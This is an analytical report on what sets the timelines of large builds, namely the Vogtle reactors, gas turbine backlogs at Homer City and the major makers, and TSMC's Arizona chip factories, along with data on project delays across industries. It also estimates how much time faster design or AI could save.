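In the Massachusetts Institute of Technology study *2024 Total Cost Projection of Next AP1000*, Shirvan (2024) expects the next two US units to take 80 to 96 months from first concrete to operation. Spangler and colleagues (2025) forecast about seven years for the next pair, six for the third and five and a half for the fourth, which is still longer than the 42 months that the 2006 schedule allowed for the first. Their most optimistic case assumes that American builders improve as quickly as Chinese ones, and the next pair then takes 70 months.

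The two forecasts agree partly because they share data and an author, Shirvan. Both start from Vogtle's results and remove the problems that should not recur. Both also count from first concrete, so they exclude the time needed for licensing and site preparation. They depend on companies ordering more reactors soon. About 30,000 people trained at Vogtle, and the longer the gap before the next project, the fewer of them will be available.

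Shirvan's list of avoidable problems gives a second estimate of what the unfinished design cost Vogtle. The three largest are inexperienced staff, the new licensing process and the incomplete design, in that order, and together they account for 65% of the expected savings. As the third largest, the design accounts for at most about 22%. The licensing process was expensive mainly because the design kept changing, so the two should be counted together, and their combined share is at most 43%. Kozeracki and colleagues, who draw on Shirvan's work, estimate that Vogtle cost about $6,700 per kilowatt more than the next plant should. They attribute $1,600 of that to licensing an unfinished design and $1,000 to starting construction with one, which together make up 39% of the extra cost.

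The design's share may be different for time than for cost, as the delays from late equipment suggest. If the 39% did apply to time, the design would account for 11 to 17 of the 28 to 44 months that Shirvan expects the next units to save, or 9 to 14% of the 124 months that unit 3 took. If the design accounted for the entire saving, the figure would be 23 to 35%. Finishing the drawings first would also have taken time, so the gain would have been smaller, unless engineers had finished them before the owners were ready to build.

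The next AP1000 outside China should help separate the causes of Vogtle's delay. Westinghouse has contracts for three in Poland, where the design will be finished but most of the suppliers and crews will be new to it. If the first Polish unit takes close to the 56 months achieved in China, the unfinished design was probably the main problem at Vogtle. If it takes nine years, the suppliers and crews probably mattered more.

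## A gas-fired power plant: the wait for turbines and other long-lead equipment

Parts reached Vogtle late partly because their drawings kept changing. The maker of a large gas turbine finishes the design before selling it, but in 2026 a customer could still wait about five years for delivery. The turbine burns gas to spin a generator, and in most large plants its hot exhaust also makes steam to drive a second turbine. Few companies can build the largest and most efficient models, and the opening dates of many gas plants now depend on those companies' backlogs.

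### Homer City

Developers are building a 4.5-gigawatt (GW) gas plant and a data-centre campus on the site of a former coal plant at Homer City, about an hour east of Pittsburgh (Axios, 2026). The plant will power the campus and supply the regional grid. The construction magazine ENR puts the cost of the power equipment and site preparation at more than $10 billion, excluding the data centres. The developer, Homer City Redevelopment, chose seven GE Vernova turbines.

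| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | The contractor, Kiewit, starts front-end engineering |
| March 2025 | Crews bring down the coal plant's chimneys and cooling towers |
| April 2025 | The developers announce the plant and the turbine supplier |
| About April 2026 | The first structural steel goes up |
| Late 2026 (planned) | The first turbine arrives |
| 2027 (planned) | First power |

Approval overlapped with construction. By May 2026 nearly 1,300 people were working on the site, and crews had moved about 3 million cubic yards of earth and were laying foundations. By then Pennsylvania had issued 14 of the 18 main environmental permits, and the developers had six of their eight building permits (Offshore Source, 2026). They had the most important permit, the state air permit, which authorises construction and initial operation (Homer City Generation, 2026). The state was still issuing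 smaller approvals in June, when its environmental agency authorised engines for use during construction (Pennsylvania DEP, 2026). By September the workforce had passed 1,800.

Using the old coal plant's site also saved time. Much of the infrastructure, including transmission, was already in place, according to the American Public Power Association. A developer on an empty site would have to apply for a new grid connection, which can take years.

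The developers also got their turbines unusually quickly. In May 2025 GE Vernova had 29 GW of firm orders and 21 GW of reservations, according to Axios' *AI isn't only driver of gas turbine demand, GE Vernova exec says* (2025). Even at 20 GW a year, a rate the company had not yet reached, building all 50 GW would have taken two and a half years. The first Homer City turbine was due within 20 months of the project's announcement, so the developers had probably ordered or reserved their turbines well before the announcement.

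### How the queue sets the wait

If a factory delivers in the order in which customers sign, a new customer's turbine comes out once the factory has built everything already on its books:

waiting time ≈ orders held ÷ yearly output

The formula underestimates the wait when the order book is short, because a factory needs time to build a turbine even if it has no other customers. Just after the pandemic the wait was about two years, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), and some of that was probably manufacturing time.

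At the end of June 2026, GE Vernova had 116 GW of gas turbines under contract. Of this, 53 GW were firm orders and 63 GW were slot reservations, which hold a place in the production schedule before the customer places a firm order. The company planned to reach an output of 20 GW a year in the third quarter of 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026).

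Dividing 116 by 20 gives 5.8 years, but this overestimates the wait because output should rise. Adding up the planned output year by year gives a better estimate. The figures for 2027 and 2029 below are rough midpoints between the company's targets.

| Period | Output | Total since mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2026 | 10 GW | 10 GW |
| 2027 | 22 GW | 32 GW |
| 2028 | 24 GW | 56 GW |
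| 2029 | 27 GW | 83 GW |
| 2030 | 30 GW | 113 GW |

The factories would finish the last of the 116 GW in early 2031, about 4.6 years after the count. The 53 GW of firm orders alone would take about two and a half years, until the end of 2028. The longer estimate fits the company's sales, since in July it was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*).

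The table may be optimistic. Scott Strazik, GE Vernova's chief executive, said in the summer that the company had sold more than half of its 2031 output (Jaffe 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*). If that means at least 15 GW, only about 101 GW of the contracts fall before 2031, although the table shows capacity for 113 GW. Either some earlier slots were unsold or the company expected to build less than its targets imply. It shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter, or 12 GW a year, though shipments vary by quarter.

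The queue has grown much faster than the factories. GE Vernova (2025) had 55 GW under contract in the middle of 2025, less than half the total a year later. Growth then slowed, and at the end of October Strazik told investors that orders and reservations had fallen off (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*). The company had signed contracts for 52 GW since January (ServerNews, 2026, *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*). It signed at least 17 GW in the first quarter, when the total rose from 83 to 100 GW, and 20 GW in the second, which leaves at most 15 GW for the third.

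GE Vernova expected to have at least 130 GW of gas turbines under contract by the end of 2026, up from its July forecast of 125 GW. If it meets its planned output and produces 30 GW again in 2031, it would finish building those turbines near the end of that year.

### Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi

The other two large makers also have long queues, but their figures are harder to compare.

| Maker, mid-2026 | Orders held | Yearly output | Orders ÷ output | Quoted wait or delivery date |
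|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova, with reservations | 116 GW | 20 GW, rising | 5.8 years | 2031 |
| GE Vernova, firm orders only | 53 GW | 20 GW, rising | 2.7 years | |
| Siemens Energy, orders | 69 GW | 15–16 GW | about 4½ years | about three years |
| Mitsubishi, orders | 32–35 GW | perhaps 7–8 GW | about 4½ years | 2031–2034 |

Siemens Energy's three-year wait is shorter than its 69 GW order book suggests, even though that figure excludes reservations. This is partly because output is rising and partly because the company does not deliver strictly in the order in which customers sign. S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026) reports that the company had sold all its slots until its 2028 financial year while those for 2029 and 2030 were still filling up. Some customers must have chosen late dates and left earlier ones free. The wait evidently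 also varies by model and region, because one of the company's American sales executives said in April that it was filling orders for 2030 and 2031 (Womack, *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog*, 2026).

Mitsubishi's annual output of 7 to 8 GW is inferred by spreading its 32 to 35 GW of orders over four and a half years, since its order book is full through 2030. Its ratio of orders to annual output therefore only restates the four-and-a-half-year assumption. The 35 GW figure is for its large turbines.

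### A developer who orders today

A developer who signs with GE Vernova in December 2026 would get a turbine near the end of 2031. If the plant then takes about a year to start producing power, as planned at Homer City, it would open near the end of 2032, six years after the order. Homer City's developers took about two years to get from the start of front-end engineering to a site nearly ready for turbines. At that pace, the developer ordering in 2026 would have about three years to spare.

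Faster engineering, permits or groundwork would therefore not bring the opening forward. The only design work that affects the opening date is what the developer must finish before signing, such as choosing the plant's size and type of turbine. If that takes three months and the other steps are unchanged, design accounts for 3 of the 75 months, or 4%.

Saving those three months can bring a turbine's delivery forward by more than three months. GE Vernova signed contracts for 20 GW in the second quarter of 2026, which is eight months of output at the rate planned for 2030. A developer who was ready in April instead of July could have received its turbine about eight months earlier. In the third quarter, the company signed at most 15 GW, so being ready three months earlier could have brought delivery forward by six months or less. But the early developer takes a place in the queue that another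 customer would have had. If AI sped up every developer's studies equally, they would all join the queue sooner and the factories would build no more turbines.

Transformers and switchgear, which connect the plant to the grid, also take years to arrive. GE Vernova's electrification business, which makes both, had $42.2 billion of equipment on order in October 2026 and quarterly revenue of $3.9 billion, according to Phillips (2026), in *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group*. At that rate, the orders equal about 2.7 years of revenue. A developer can order this equipment two years after the turbines and still have it in time, but forgetting to order it could leave the plant with turbines and no way to sell its power.

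### Why reservations may overstate demand

A developer can reserve a turbine before it has permits, a loan or a customer for the electricity. Some of these projects will fail. A developer can also reserve with two makers and buy from whichever delivers first, in which case both makers count the same plant. Rising prices are another reason to reserve early. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be almost 50% higher than in 2025.

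One test of turbine reservations is how quickly they become firm orders. Siemens Energy aims to convert them within 6 to 12 months on average. GE Vernova converted 10 GW in the second quarter, and at that pace its 63 GW of reservations would take about 19 months. That is slower, but its customers are often reserving turbines for 2030 or later, so they have less reason to hurry.

If a third of GE Vernova's reservations disappeared, the queue would shrink by 21 GW and a customer at the end of it would get a turbine about eight months sooner. But other buyers might take the free slots. Christian Bruch, Siemens Energy's chief executive, said in August that the rush of American data-centre orders had led buyers who wanted turbines for other uses to delay their decisions. Those buyers are not in the order book, so the figures leave out some real demand and also include some that is doubtful.

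Data centres account for a growing but uncertain part of the queue. In May 2025 GE Vernova said about a third of its reservations were linked to them. In autumn 2026 data-centre operators were about a fifth of its roughly 100 gas customers, but this counts companies rather than gigawatts and leaves out utilities that buy turbines to supply data centres. At Siemens Energy, data-centre developers account for most new orders, according to the sales executive Womack quoted. A fall in AI spending could therefore shorten the wait considerably, though turbine makers would probably also cut back their expansion plans.

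### What limits output

Javier Cavada, who runs Mitsubishi Power's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told S&P Global that the limit was the capacity of the whole supply chain, not demand or capital. He put demand at over 100 GW a year, compared with an average of 30 GW in the decade before the pandemic.

The hottest blades are among the hardest turbine parts to make. The gas around them is hotter than the melting point of their nickel alloy, so air has to flow through narrow channels inside each blade to cool it. Foundries make a wax copy of the blade around a ceramic core, coat it in layers of ceramic, melt out the wax and pour in molten metal under vacuum. They cool the mould slowly from one end so that the metal forms a single crystal or a few long ones, which resist stretching in the heat. They then dissolve the core, leaving the channels. A small flaw can ruin the casting.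 Only a few foundries can do this at the required size and quality, and they also make blades for jet engines.

Suppliers forge the rotor's large steel or nickel-alloy discs under heavy presses. Machinists then cut the discs, casings and blade roots to fine tolerances, often on made-to-order machine tools. GE Vernova had installed about 325 new machines in its turbine factories by mid-2026 and expected to have about 400 by the end of the year. Each one needs trained staff, and a new machinist or foundry worker takes months or years to become fully productive.

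Turbine makers have also been through earlier busts. Orders collapsed after an American boom in the early 2000s and fell again in the 2010s. In 2017 Siemens, which then owned what is now Siemens Energy, estimated that the world's factories could build about 400 large turbines a year, while demand was about 110. Late that year, GE and Siemens announced almost 19,000 job cuts between them, mostly in their power businesses.

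That history helps explain why the makers are expanding more slowly than their order books have grown. Mitsubishi aims to double its 2024 capacity, but its finance chief told investors that it was not immediately seeking to book twice as many orders. An analyst at BNP Paribas said that GE Vernova's move to 30 GW would depend on firm orders. The makers evidently have the money to expand faster. In October GE Vernova doubled its share buyback limit to $20 billion. Siemens Energy earned €4.1 billion in its 2026 financial year (Dobler, *Siemens Energy verdient im Rekordjahr 4,1 Milliarden Euro*, 2026) and announced a further buyback of up to €9 billion (Windkraft-Journal, *Alle Finanzziele erreicht*, 2026).

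Expanding an existing turbine factory takes roughly two to four years. Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog* describes the company's plan to reach 24 GW of capacity by 2028, with the additions split between France and South Carolina. In 2026 the company set a target of 30 GW, to be reached about four years later. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, has said that much of the extra capacity will fit inside existing factories. Siemens Energy has moved faster, adding capacity for about 30 medium-sized turbines since 2025.

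A company that has never made large gas turbines needs much longer to supply one. Doosan, a South Korean maker of power equipment, began developing its own large gas turbine in 2013, and the first entered commercial service ten years later.

Expanding production faster would shorten the wait only slightly, because most of it comes from orders that GE Vernova has already accepted. If the company reached 30 GW a year in 2028 instead of 2030, it would build 9 GW more by the end of 2029, and a customer at the back of the queue would get a turbine less than four months sooner.

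### Reactor forgings and lithography machines

The vessel that holds the core of a large water-cooled reactor is made from rings of very thick steel. A forge casts an ingot that can weigh several hundred tonnes, shapes it under a press with a force of about 14,000 tonnes, and then heat-treats and machines it. Welders join the rings, and inspectors check each weld. The whole job takes about three to four years. Japan Steel Works, Doosan and a few companies in China and Russia can make the largest pieces, but no forge in the United States can.

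Reservations in the same industry have disappeared in the past. In about 2008 Japan Steel Works could make the heavy forgings for only about four reactors a year, and American utilities paid deposits years in advance to secure them. The company roughly tripled its capacity over the next four years. But natural gas became cheap, and the Fukushima accident in 2011 turned several countries against nuclear power. American companies had applied to build more than two dozen reactors, but only the two at Vogtle have opened.

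Advanced chip factories have even less choice of supplier, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on their chips. ASML sold 44 of them in 2024 and 48 in 2025. At the end of 2025 it held about €39 billion of orders for all types of machine, or about 1.6 years of sales at that year's rate of about €24.5 billion. That is close to the 12 to 18 months that an EUV machine usually takes from order to delivery, and a chip company can build the factory during that time.

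Each EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts. Its mirrors come from a single supplier, the German company Zeiss, which has to polish them until the remaining bumps are smaller than an atom. ASML therefore has to persuade its suppliers to expand years before it knows how many machines it will sell. In 2022 it planned to be able to make 90 standard EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, almost twice what it sold in 2025.

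### What better design could change

A developer can get turbines sooner by designing the plant around *aeroderivative* turbines, which are adapted from jet engines and are much smaller than the ones at Homer City. GE Vernova sold 61 of them in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 52 large turbines. But Dominion Energy's Bushy Park plant in South Carolina, which uses one GE Vernova turbine, produces only 52 megawatts, so it would take about 87 plants of that size to match Homer City.

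Small turbines running without a steam turbine also burn roughly 50% more gas than the best large plants for the same output. They turn about 40% of the gas's energy into electricity, while the best large plants turn just over 60%. Many buyers now accept this. Siemens Energy's head of investor relations said on a June call that speed was "currently more critical than efficiency", S&P Global reported. But small turbines have their own order books, and many of their blades come from the same kind of foundry as those of large turbines, so if enough developers switched, the wait for small turbines would lengthen.

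A developer could also prepare designs for more than one maker's turbine. The machines differ in dimensions, foundations and exhausts, so engineers would have to draw much of the plant twice. This costs more but need not take longer if two teams work in parallel, and AI could make the second set of drawings cheap. If a developer could get a Siemens Energy turbine in three years instead of waiting five for one from GE Vernova, the second design would save two years, unless the earlier delivery slots had gone by the time the developer was ready to sign.

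Some reactors can be designed to avoid the wait for the heaviest forgings. TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor runs at close to atmospheric pressure, so its vessel can have thin walls and doesn't need them. New manufacturing methods can save time on vessels that do. In 2024 the British company Sheffield Forgemasters used an electron beam to weld a full-size test vessel for a small reactor in less than a day, a job that it said normally takes about a year. Regulators and customers still have to accept the method before it can shorten a real project.

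Better software could also raise the output of existing factories. Suppose a foundry scraps 20% of its blades, and AI that adjusts the furnaces and spots flaws earlier cuts that to 10%. The foundry would produce 12.5% more good blades with the same equipment. If blades were the only limit on GE Vernova's output, its planned 24 GW a year would rise by 3 GW, three-quarters of the increase it plans between 2026 and 2028. The gain would probably be smaller, because the company would soon run short of something else, such as forged discs or people to assemble the turbines.

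## A chip factory: TSMC in Arizona

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced chips, which other companies design. In May 2020 it announced a $12 billion factory in Phoenix, Arizona. The plan has since grown to 12 plants and $265 billion. The first factory has made chips in volume since late 2024, the second is receiving its machines, and TSMC broke ground on the fifth on 4 December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

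The second Phoenix building stood without its machines for about 18 months, mostly because TSMC had postponed production there. The developer of a gas plant can also be left waiting for a turbine, in that case because the manufacturer has a backlog of orders. Once its machines work, a chip factory still needs months of trial runs, because at first too many of the chips are faulty.

### The phases of a chip factory

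Companies rarely publish a date for every step, so most of the lengths below are rough estimates. The 14 months for permits and design is a US figure from Exyte, an engineering company that has helped build close to 300 chip factories.

| Phase | Rough length | What it can overlap with |
|---|---|---|
| Site choice | 6–12 months | Early design |
| Utilities | 1–3 years | Almost everything before the tools start running |
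| Permits and design | 14 months before construction | The first months of construction |
| Shell | 12–18 months | Detailed engineering |
| Cleanroom | 6–12 months | The end of the shell |
| Tool installation and hook-up | 6–12 months for the first production line | The end of the cleanroom |
| Process qualification | 3–9 months | Later tool installation |
| Ramp-up | 6–18 months | Installation of further tools |

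Choosing a site is harder for a chip factory than for most other factories. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists what a modern plant needs. The land must be free of earthquakes and well away from highways, airports and railways, because vibration disturbs the machines. The plant may use five million gallons of water a day and as much electricity as 50,000 homes. It also needs an international airport nearby, since one extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine travels in 40 freight containers on three cargo planes and 20 trucks. TSMC's first Phoenix site covers more than 1,100 acres.

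*Utilities* can hold up a project for years, as land and water did at SK hynix's site in Yongin. Phoenix moved quickly, agreeing six months after TSMC's announcement to provide about $200 million for roads, sewers and other infrastructure, according to iClarified's *TSMC Says Construction on Arizona Chip Plant is 'Well Under Way'* (2021), which relays a Bloomberg report.

*Permits and design* depend on the factory's machines, which the industry calls tools. Each tool has its own weight, power and exhaust requirements, and tolerance for vibration, and the manufacturing process determines which tools the factory will hold. Engineers can still size a building before the owner chooses a process if they leave some margin.

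The *shell* is the building itself, including the thick concrete floor that keeps the tools still. Shells account for 20 to 40% of the cost of a new factory, according to VerWey. Crews then fit out the *cleanroom*, where fans push filtered air down from the ceiling and out through holes in the floor to carry dust away.

The work becomes most specialised during *tool installation and hook-up*. Semiconductor Digest reports that a large factory has about 2,000 tools, each with an average of 50 connections for power, gases, chemicals, water and exhaust. That makes about 100,000 connections. Many carry gases that must stay so pure that a badly welded pipe can spoil the chips.

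In *process qualification*, engineers run test wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, and adjust the tools until enough of the chips work. An advanced wafer goes through many hundreds of steps and takes roughly three months to finish, so engineers wait a long time to learn whether a change to an early step worked. Customers also have to qualify their own chips on the new line.

*Ramp-up* is expensive because the owner pays for the whole factory before it runs at full capacity. The first Phoenix factory began volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, but its costs only started to reduce the company's profit margin in the second quarter of 2025, according to TSMC (2025).

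### The first three Phoenix factories

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 4-nanometre class | 3-nanometre class | 2-nanometre class and A16, a later process |
| Announced | May 2020 | December 2022 | April 2024 |
| Construction began | April 2021 | By December 2022 | April 2025 |
| First tools | Around the start of 2023 | Fourth quarter of 2026 | September 2027 (planned) |
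| Volume production | Fourth quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | By the end of the decade (planned) |
| Construction start to first tools | About 21 months | About 46 months | 29 months |
| First tools to volume production | About 22 months | 9 to 11 months | No firm date |

TSMC started building its first Arizona factory 11 months after announcing it and began volume production about 43 months later. In 2022, TechPowerUp relayed reports that labour shortages would delay tool installation from the third quarter of that year to the first quarter of 2023. In July 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told analysts that the site had too few workers trained to install the equipment (*Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2023). The company sent technicians from Taiwan to train local crews and moved its production target from 2024 to 2025.

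It then beat the new target by a few months. The factory's yield, the share of its chips that work, is now comparable to yields at TSMC's plants in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. Apple expects to receive more than 100 million chips from the factory in 2026.

The second factory should go from first tools to volume production in about half the time the first one took. TSMC has made 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan since 2022, and its Phoenix staff and suppliers now have a working plant to learn from. The schedule could still slip, because tool installation began only this autumn.

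The third factory's tools should start to arrive in September 2027, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). If this factory also needs a little under a year to go from tool arrival to volume production, production would start in the summer or autumn of 2028. TSMC has promised production only by the end of the decade, and the 2-nanometre process is newer than the one in the second factory, so qualification may well take longer.

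### Why the second building waited for its tools

Construction of the second factory had already started when TSMC announced it in December 2022, aiming to begin production in 2026. Thirteen months later Liu postponed production to 2027 or 2028. Crews were building the shell, he said, but TSMC had not decided which technology to put in it, and the decision depended partly on how much the US government would pay, according to Data Center Dynamics' *TSMC announces further delays at its $40bn Arizona fabs* (2024). ABC15's *TSMC could delay production start date for second Arizona chip factory* reports that the date also depended on customer demand.

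The government offered TSMC up to $6.6 billion in April 2024. The second factory was still due to open in 2028 when the award was made final, according to NIST, the federal agency that ran the subsidy programme.

Construction of the second factory still kept roughly to the original timetable, although the tools followed the later one. In April 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that construction was complete, ahead of schedule, according to ABC15's *TSMC finishes construction of second chip factory ahead of schedule*. The original plan, for production in 2026, would have needed a finished building by about early 2025.

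Finishing the building early made financial sense. Exyte puts the cost of a leading-edge factory at more than $20 billion, including $4 billion to $6 billion for the building. An empty building ties up about a quarter of the money, while idle tools would tie up the rest and lose value as the industry moves to newer processes. The owner of a finished building can also respond faster when demand rises.

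By July 2025 customers wanted more chips made in America, and Wei was working to bring volume production forward by several quarters, according to Axios' *TSMC speeds up chip factory expansion in Phoenix* (2025). In January 2026 he moved the target from 2028 to the second half of 2027 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production*, 2026). By October the company was installing tools and expected to start volume production in the third quarter, 张 reported from its earnings call in *台积电法说会* (2026).

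TSMC has not explained why the tools took until late 2026, and three things may have contributed.

- The cleanroom was probably not ready in April 2025. Crews had only begun fitting it out early that year, according to TweakTown's *TSMC to begin construction on 3rd fab in Arizona in mid-2025*, so the building may have been idle for closer to a year than 18 months.
- Tools have long lead times. If TSMC ordered its lithography machines when it decided to speed up in the spring of 2025, the last of them would have come in the autumn of 2026, after the usual 12 to 18 months.
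- Other TSMC factories needed the same machines. The company's finance chief said in October that equipment was in short supply, and TSMC was also preparing a new 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, for production in the first half of 2027.

TweakTown reported in early 2025 that the tools would arrive at the end of March 2026, so they may have come about half a year late even by the faster plan. None of this suggests that unfinished drawings caused the delay. TSMC could not order tools because it had not decided on a manufacturing process, but it was waiting for subsidies and customers, and faster engineering would not have brought either.

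### Exyte's comparison of regions

Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at Exyte, has compared how many months it takes to build a chip factory in different parts of the world. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives his figures.

| Region | Permits and design before construction | Construction | Total | Saving if the first phase took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
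| United States | 14 | 24 | 38 | 37% |
| Europe | 10 | 24 | 34 | 29% |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 | 16 | 23 | 30% |
| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 19 | 32% |

Removing the first phase entirely would cut the US total from 38 months to 24. Faster design before construction would save less than those 14 months, because they cover permits as well as design. If the engineers needed six months of design before they could apply for permits, and the authorities then took eight, instant design would save six months, or 16% of the total. If the authorities needed all 14 months for studies that could start on the first day, instant design would save nothing.

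Tom's Hardware also gives a range for permits and design in each region, such as 14 to 20 months in the US and 6 to 13 in Taiwan, but doesn't explain it. The lower figure is always the month construction starts, so the upper one probably marks the end of design work that continues during construction. If so, builders in every region overlap design and construction for six to eight months. If the range instead reflects differences between projects, 38 months is a best case for the US, and a slow project would take 44.

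American builders take eight months longer than Taiwanese builders to start construction and 11 months longer to complete it, so nearly 60% of the difference in total time comes after construction begins. If design and permitting were as fast in the US as in Taiwan, but construction took as long as it does now, a US factory would still take 30 months.

TSMC's first Phoenix factory took 54 months from announcement to volume production, compared with Exyte's figure of 38 months for the United States. Part of the difference arises because Blaschitz counts only until a factory can start making wafers.

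### Georgetown's 635 factories

VerWey used an industry database to measure the time from the start of construction to production at 635 factories built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The average was 682 days, or about 22 months. Japan was fastest, at 584 days, followed by South Korea at 620 and Taiwan at 654. The Americas averaged 736 days, and only Southeast Asia was slower.

In these averages, Taiwan is only 11% faster than the Americas, whereas Exyte's construction times differ by almost half. The gap has widened, however. The US average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while Taiwan's rose from 610 to 642. The difference in the 2010s was about nine months, close to Exyte's 11. But Taiwan's average for that decade was 21 months, compared with Exyte's 13. Exyte's figure may describe what an experienced builder can achieve on a good project. Blaschitz illustrated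 his point with one very large factory that had taken about 20 months in all.

VerWey argues that permits are part of the reason US factories take longer to build, but his figures start after the first permits are in hand, so permits needed to break ground cannot explain the extra 253 days. Permits required during construction might, and so might lack of practice, since the number of new US factories fell from 55 in the 1990s to 22 in the 2010s. China, by contrast, built 14 factories in the 1990s and 95 in the 2010s, and its average build time fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675.

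The sample also leaves out expansions of existing sites, which TSMC and Samsung often undertake. It includes only factories that had started production by December 2020, so slow recent projects are missing and the latest averages are probably too low, as with S&P's averages for mines.

The regional averages also mix factories of very different sizes. Among those that could start at least 100,000 wafers a month, Taiwan's took 731 days on average, longer than China's 655 and about the same as Exyte's 24 months for the US. However, Taiwan had only four factories of that size, and the US had none.

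### Why Taiwan builds faster

TSMC's own plans allow more time in the United States than in Taiwan. In October 2026 Wei announced another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, which should start volume production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. A month after that announcement, TSMC filed for local tax breaks on a possible factory in Texas that would begin production in 2031 (Downing, 2026, *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*). The comparison exaggerates the gap, because TSMC may have done much of the preparation in Tainan before the announcement and has less reason to hurry in Texas, where it has budgeted most of the tools for 2030.

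Blaschitz credits Taiwan's speed mainly to experience. TSMC plans 13 more advanced factories on the island over the next few years, so crews and suppliers can move from one to the next and need less guidance. Taiwanese drawings leave out about half of what Western ones contain, he said, because the workers "do it every day". Taiwanese engineers so have less to draw before the crews can start. AI could make the fuller American drawings easy to produce, but crews new to the work would still have to read them, ask questions and correct their mistakes.

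Taiwanese crews also work around the clock. Exyte estimates that a large factory takes 30 to 40 million hours of labour. At 2,000 hours per worker per year, that means 7,500 to 10,000 people on site for 24 months, which fits the nearly 10,000 that TSMC has had working in Phoenix each day. Finishing in 13 months would take 14,000 to 18,000 people, and because a site has limited room, some would have to work at night. Experienced crews probably also need fewer hours in total.

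Taiwan's other advantage is its suppliers. Wei said in January 2025 that chemicals cost five times as much in the US, and that TSMC was shipping sulphuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and trucking it to Arizona. This mostly affects cost, but missing parts also take longer to arrive when suppliers are across an ocean.

### Wei's 18,000 rules

Wei blamed permits too, in a talk at National Taiwan University reported in Reuters' *TSMC's US plant unlikely to get latest chip tech before Taiwan* (2025). "Every step requires a permit", he said, and even after approval the work takes at least twice as long as in Taiwan. He also blamed a shortage of skilled workers, gaps in the supply chain and a lack of regulations for building chip plants.

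That last complaint explains his best-known figure. TSMC "ended up establishing 18,000 rules", at a cost of $35 million, because existing regulations did not cover a factory of this kind. It paid a team of experts to work the rules out with the local government. The figure therefore reflects gaps in the regulations more than existing red tape.

The $35 million was 0.3% of the original $12 billion budget, but that doesn't measure how long crews waited for the rules, and Wei did not say. He also had a reason to stress the difficulties, because he was explaining why TSMC's newest technology would reach Taiwan before Arizona. An AI model could draft thousands of such rules quickly, but city officials would still have to agree to them. Later factories on the same site can reuse most of the rules.

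TSMC began building the first factory in April 2021, before Congress had created the subsidy that made the project subject to federal environmental review, so the review did not delay the start. Micron's New York project, by contrast, went through its 20,000-page review before breaking ground. Congress has since exempted some chip factories from federal environmental assessments.

### Faster design and faster trial runs

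If design work alone had delayed the first Phoenix factory during the 11 months before construction, instant design would have saved 20% of the 54 months. The actual saving would probably have been much smaller, because TSMC also needed permits and the city's commitment to roads and sewers during those months.

AI might save more time after the tools are installed. Suppose engineers need three full rounds of test wafers, and each round takes three months in the factory and two weeks of analysis, or ten and a half months in total. Instant analysis would save six weeks. Analysis good enough to make one round unnecessary would save three and a half months. Engineers already shorten the process by overlapping rounds and testing short stretches of the sequence separately, so the actual savings would be smaller. TSMC also brings to Phoenix processes that its engineers have already debugged in Taiwan,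 so AI has less time to save there than at a company developing a new process in a new factory.

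## How late large projects run, and in which phases

A project usually has several plans, and how late it is depends on which one is compared with the result. TSMC's first Phoenix factory, for example, was on time by its first plan and early by its second. Most researchers who study lateness across many projects use the plan in force when the owner decides to build, so they do not count delays before that decision. By that measure, on average, clean-energy projects take about 50% longer than planned and mines about 25% longer, though more than half of the mines finish less than 10% late.

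### Flyvbjerg's database

The best-known data on project results come from Bent Flyvbjerg, a specialist in large projects at Oxford, and Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy he owns. In Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023), Flyvbjerg's co-author says that of more than 16,000 projects, a little under half came in on budget and 8.5% came in both on budget and on time. The Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) reports similar shares for the database, which had by then grown to more than 22,000 projects. Half kept to budget, 8% kept to both budget and schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

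A project that opens a week late counts the same in these shares as one that opens a decade late. The shares may also describe software better than power plants. Oxford Global Projects supplied much of the data for the UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020), in which about three-quarters of the projects with cost figures were IT systems. Fewer than a third as many projects had schedule figures as had cost figures.

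The British figures show how late each type of project ran, measured from the full business case, when the owner decides to build.

| Type of project | Number | Mean delay | Median delay | 80% were no later than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 133 | 28% | 20% | 61% |
| Roads | 340 | 20% | 11% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 17% | 4% | 40% |
| Buildings | 112 | 32% | 5% | 68% |
| IT | 1,318 | 28% | 0% | 58% |

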